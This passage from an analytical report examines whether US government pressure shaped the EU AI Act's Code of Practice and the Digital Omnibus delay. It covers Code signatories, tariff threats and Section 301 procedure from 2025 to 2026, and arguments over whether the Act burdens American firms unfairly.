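| Clarity on copyright | Drops a measure on checking datasets obtained from others; defines more narrowly which piracy websites companies must avoid | Partly met |

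The drop from sixteen commitments to ten overstates how much lighter the Code became. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment on outside assessors, and the final Code covers them in an appendix instead. The copyright changes are more substantial. A company that buys a dataset no longer promises to ask how the seller collected it. When it collects data from the web itself, it must avoid piracy sites that courts or public authorities have identified, which is easier than judging each site. On 24 July, the Commission also published a template for the training-data summaries that the Act requires, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

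Benifei and his colleagues failed to get large-scale discrimination back on the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The final list has four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, so the code still partly covers discrimination.

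None of these changes can be credited to the US government with much confidence. Companies also wanted a lighter Code, and had asked for it earlier and through better channels. The public record contains no clear evidence of government influence, such as a change that Washington requested and industry did not, or a drafter's account of giving way to the letter. The letter may still have given the companies more influence, because ignoring them now risked damaging relations with Washington. The Commission rejected the request that depended most on government power, which was to pause the Act.

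### Who signed

Most of the large American developers signed the Code, which their government had opposed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada, according to News From The States. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

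In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google wrote that the final version was "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than earlier ones, but that it still worried about trade secrets, slow approvals and departures from EU copyright law. These objections overlapped with the US government's, but signing the final Code gave Google a simpler way to show that it complied with a law it had to obey anyway.

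Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July that the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", an argument close to the one in the American letter. But Kaplan had already said in February, two months before the letter, that Meta would not sign the version then on offer. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet in the spring had seen no sign that the change of administration was leading American companies to pull back from the Code.

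## Tariff negotiations and the delay of the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital rules. Most threats concerned the DMA, the DSA or national taxes on digital services, and officials rarely mentioned the AI Act. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, and many people took this for a concession to Washington.

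### How a tariff threat works

A tariff is a tax on imported goods, so the US cannot put one on a regulation. It can put one on cars or wine and offer to remove it if the regulation changes. The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the US finds unfair to its commerce. The process usually has three steps:

1. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) names the regulation as a trade barrier. This has no legal effect by itself.
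2. USTR opens an investigation, asks the foreign government for consultations and collects comments from the public.
3. If USTR finds the practice unfair, it proposes tariffs, takes more comments and decides which goods to hit. The goods need have no connection with the practice.

France faced similar pressure over its 2019 tax on the revenues of large digital companies. USTR found that the tax discriminated against American firms such as Google, and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on French sparkling wine, cheese and handbags. This gave winemakers a strong reason to complain to their government about a tax that had nothing to do with them. The US later approved a 25% tariff on a shorter list of goods, but suspended it before collecting any money.

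USTR took the first step on the AI Act before Trump returned to office, when it complained about protection for source code in its March 2024 report.

### The threats of 2025

On 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump signed a memorandum on foreign taxes, fines and regulations. He promised tariffs or other responses to measures that the administration considered unfair to American companies. He also told USTR to consider reviving its investigations of digital services taxes in France and five other countries, and ordered a review of European practices that might lead American companies to restrict speech. The White House's fact sheet mentioned the DMA and the DSA. Neither document mentioned the AI Act, though the memorandum was broad enough to cover it.

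Trump and von der Leyen agreed the outline of a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland, in July. The joint statement of 21 August set a 15% ceiling on US tariffs for most European goods. It also committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU's only specific promise on regulation in that area was not to adopt network usage fees, which would make large websites pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement does not name the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA, although the negotiators were willing to name laws when they could agree on what to say about them, as they did with EU laws on deforestation, carbon and supply chains. It also recorded the EU's intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

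The two sides soon disagreed about what the digital clause meant. The Commission insisted that it had kept its freedom to regulate. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and chip export limits on countries with digital taxes, "digital services legislation" or "digital markets regulations". The last two phrases clearly refer to the platform laws.

In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European trade ministers in Brussels that the US could ease its 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU took a more "balanced" approach to digital rules. He also wanted the EU to settle its cases against American technology companies. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail. Lutnick's public offer did not single out the AI Act. The pending cases must have concerned other laws, because the AI Office could not yet fine anyone under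 the Act.

USTR went further in a post on 16 December, threatening fees and restrictions on European service companies in the US if the EU kept up what it called discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. It named Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Spotify among the companies that it said enjoyed free access to the American market. Siemens was an odd choice, because its chief executive was among the AI Act's best-known European critics. This post did not mention the Act either.

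### After the Supreme Court ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not allow Trump to impose tariffs. The decision removed the president's quickest way to carry out a tariff threat, though it did not affect the steel tariffs, which rest on a different law. Trump imposed a temporary 10% global tariff, and USTR turned to Section 301 as a replacement, as Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) explains. On 11 March USTR (2026) opened investigations of the EU and other economies, but they concerned excess manufacturing capacity (factories that can make more than the market needs), not digital rules.

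USTR published its 2026 report on trade barriers on 31 March. In the announcement, it credited tariffs and trade deals with opening foreign markets and did not name any EU law (USTR, 2026).

The European Parliament approved the tariff part of the Turnberry deal on 16 June by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions. The EU would drop most of its tariffs on American industrial goods in return for the 15% ceiling. Stan (2026) reported in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the US had explicitly linked further tariff relief to how the EU enforced the DMA and the DSA. The vote therefore left the digital dispute open. That month Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

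### The Google fine and the investigation Trump announced

In July, 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump asking for action against European technology rules, including trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Their complaint centred on the DMA and the DSA. They argued that these laws fall disproportionately on companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, a claim the Commission has consistently denied (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

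On 23 July, two days after news of the letter, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for steering customers of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

Trump responded on social media the next day. He gave notice of an immediate investigation into the "robbing" of American companies, and predicted that the EU would face "a substantial TARIFF" and that the fines would be "entirely reversed". *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) quoted a Google spokesman who thanked the administration for its engagement. The fines on technology companies that Trump objected to cannot have included any on providers of GPAI models,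 because the Commission's power to impose those did not begin until 2 August.

It is unclear whether USTR ever formally opened this investigation. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) described the administration as launching it, while Superville and Binkley wrote that the US "will open" one. A presidential post cannot legally open an investigation, since USTR must initiate the case and ask the EU for consultations. The legal scope is therefore also uncertain. Trump described the investigation broadly, but a formal notice could limit it to the DMA or extend it to other digital laws, including the AI Act.

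Even a case opened promptly would probably still be running in December. The manufacturing investigations took 259 days from opening to findings. At that pace, a case opened on 24 July would reach findings in early April 2027.

American officials kept pressing the EU through the autumn, but often over laws other than the AI Act. In August the dispute was about EU rules on human rights and the environment in supply chains, which the EU had already narrowed, but the US said not by enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). In October the US Trade Representative was examining the EU's carbon tax on imports (Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*).

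That month, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told the Financial Times that the US could retaliate against European companies and that the retaliation would be "very devastating", according to Meduza's *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation* (2026). He was talking about a proposal to reserve radio frequencies for European satellite companies, which would restrict SpaceX, and not about the AI Act. He argued that Europe does not become more competitive by making American companies less so, an argument that an opponent of the AI Act could also make.

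### The position in December 2026

The US now proposes new tariffs on the EU, on grounds unrelated to AI. On 25 November USTR (2026) found that the manufacturing practices of 14 economies, including the EU, burdened American commerce, and it proposed a 15% tariff on most EU goods. The 15% includes the existing standard tariff, so a product with a 4% standard tariff would be charged another 11%. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) gives 5 January 2027 as the deadline for comments and 25 January for the hearings.

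The proposed 15% rate is also the ceiling in the Turnberry deal, so the proposal would largely rebuild, on a new legal basis, what the EU had already accepted. A Commission spokesman nevertheless rejected the idea that Europe is a source of structural overcapacity. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the findings absurd and accused Trump of evading the Supreme Court to extract more concessions. Both reactions appear in *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

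The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections may make tariffs harder for Trump to sustain. Ron Wyden, the Democratic senator due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, promised to use every available tool to end what he called tariff chaos. He can hold hearings and promote legislation, but Trump could veto a bill that repealed the tariffs. Democrats who oppose the tariffs also don't necessarily support the AI Act, since the Biden administration also had complaints about it.

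### Does the Act burden American firms unfairly?

The threats rest on a claim that EU digital rules discriminate against American companies. Nagrath (2026) applies this claim to the AI Act in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, arguing that American firms bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs, which leaves them less money to compete with China. Nagrath wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies.

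Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, while Chinese ones receive 0.03%. American companies will therefore do most of the work of complying with the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI).

However, a large share of the costs is not necessarily disproportionate. A company with 95% of the customers would pay 95% of the costs even under a neutral law. To show discrimination, Nagrath would need evidence that an American provider pays more than a European or Chinese one in the same position, and the article has none. The article itself states that the Act binds any provider worldwide whose AI reaches users in the EU. Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI for a similar model, and a Chinese developer avoids the costs only if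 it stays out of the EU market.

The article also has no estimate of what compliance costs in total. It concentrates on fines, and points out that the ceilings depend on a company's worldwide turnover, however little of that comes from AI. Its example is Microsoft, which had a turnover of $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion:

- banned practice: 7% of $281.7 billion = $19.7 billion
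- breach of the GPAI duties: 3% of $281.7 billion = $8.5 billion

The first ceiling is well above Microsoft's $13 billion in AI revenue, while the second, which matters more for a company that develops models, is below it. But that revenue includes computing infrastructure, which the Act does not regulate, so a fine could still exceed what Microsoft earns from its models alone.

The case for using total turnover is that a ceiling based only on AI revenue would let a very large company put an unsafe model on the market at little risk to itself, especially in the early years when the model earns little. The American objection is stronger if the Commission fines companies close to the ceiling for minor documentation failures, although the Commission must weigh the gravity of each breach.

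European officials also argue that, regardless of the costs, the EU's elected institutions make its laws and foreign governments cannot bargain over them in trade talks. In practice the EU has been less strict, since the joint statement of August 2025 included promises about how it would apply its supply-chain and deforestation laws. The Commission has been firmer about digital rules.

### Washington's position and Virkkunen's reply

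The US also tried to persuade other governments not to regulate AI. On 1 September 2026, at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He said policymakers should not treat each new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". The principles went further than the démarche of April 2025, because they addressed all G20 countries and opposed new AI rules in general.

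Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, was at the same meeting and told Axios that guardrails were coming to the US anyway. According to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026), she argued that the two systems differ little in practice, though Europe regulates in advance and the US relies on court cases and hundreds of state rules.

Stan compared the claim with recent events. The Commission had sent questionnaires to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. In the US, Meta had settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook. The settlement shows that American courts can produce detailed rules for technology companies, but these rules are about social media.

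A 2025 California law is better evidence for Virkkunen's view. It required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much as the AI Act does for models with systemic risk. But its maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, far less than the 3% of worldwide turnover possible under the AI Act. Virkkunen may be right about where American law is going, but the states were leading the change and the Trump administration opposed it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

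### What caused the Digital Omnibus delay?

The case for American influence rests partly on a Financial Times report from November 2025, shortly before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The newspaper reported that the Commission was planning to pause parts of the Act under heavy pressure from large technology companies and the US government. A senior EU official told it that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. The Commission denied giving in to Washington and said the package was part of its own programme to simplify EU law.

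A denial is what one would expect in either case. The order of events is more informative.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, written for the Commission, criticises the complexity of EU technology law, including the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The US asks for a pause; European standards bodies miss their original deadline for the Act's technical standards |
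| June 2025 | Virkkunen says the EU should not rule out a delay if standards are late; Sweden's prime minister calls for a pause |
| Early July 2025 | Leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, ask for a two-year pause; the Commission refuses |
| Mid-July 2025 | The heads of Siemens and SAP call for a fundamental revision of the EU's AI rules |
| August 2025 | The US-EU joint statement does not mention the Act |
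| September 2025 | Draghi calls for a pause in the high-risk rules |
| 18 November 2025 | France and Germany call for a one-year delay of the high-risk rules |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |

The EU's competitiveness agenda predates Trump's election in November 2024. But the Commission refused to pause the AI Act in July 2025, then the EU and US reached a trade deal, and in November the Commission proposed a partial pause. This timing fits the theory that the US obtained the delay in the negotiations, but it also fits the simpler explanation that by November the standards clearly would not be ready by August 2026.

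The design of the proposal supports the simpler explanation, that the Commission sought the delay because standards were not ready. The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support was available, subject to final deadlines. The duties could therefore have started before those deadlines if the standards had arrived early. If the Commission had wanted to please Washington, it would have had little reason to add this condition. Parliament and the Council later replaced it with fixed dates, which gave companies more certainty.

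The choice of which duties to delay also suggests that the delay came from European pressure. The high-risk rules worried manufacturers such as Siemens, which builds AI into industrial products, and the final law moved much of the regulation of AI in machinery out of the Act. Developers such as OpenAI and Google had more at stake in the GPAI duties, which the Omnibus did not postpone. If Washington had been able to choose one part of the Act to delay, the GPAI duties would have been a more obvious choice. This evidence is not conclusive, since American companies also sell high-risk systems in Europe and the US had asked for a pause in the whole Act.

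If the Omnibus's delay of the AI Act was part of a bargain with the US, the EU seems to have got very little in return. Lutnick arrived in Brussels five days after the Commission proposed the delay, and still made relief on steel tariffs depend on further changes to digital rules.

The late standards and the demands of European companies and governments are probably enough to explain the delay. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to agree, or weakened the resistance of officials who feared another trade dispute. No published document or first-hand account shows that the Commission would have kept the old dates without that pressure.
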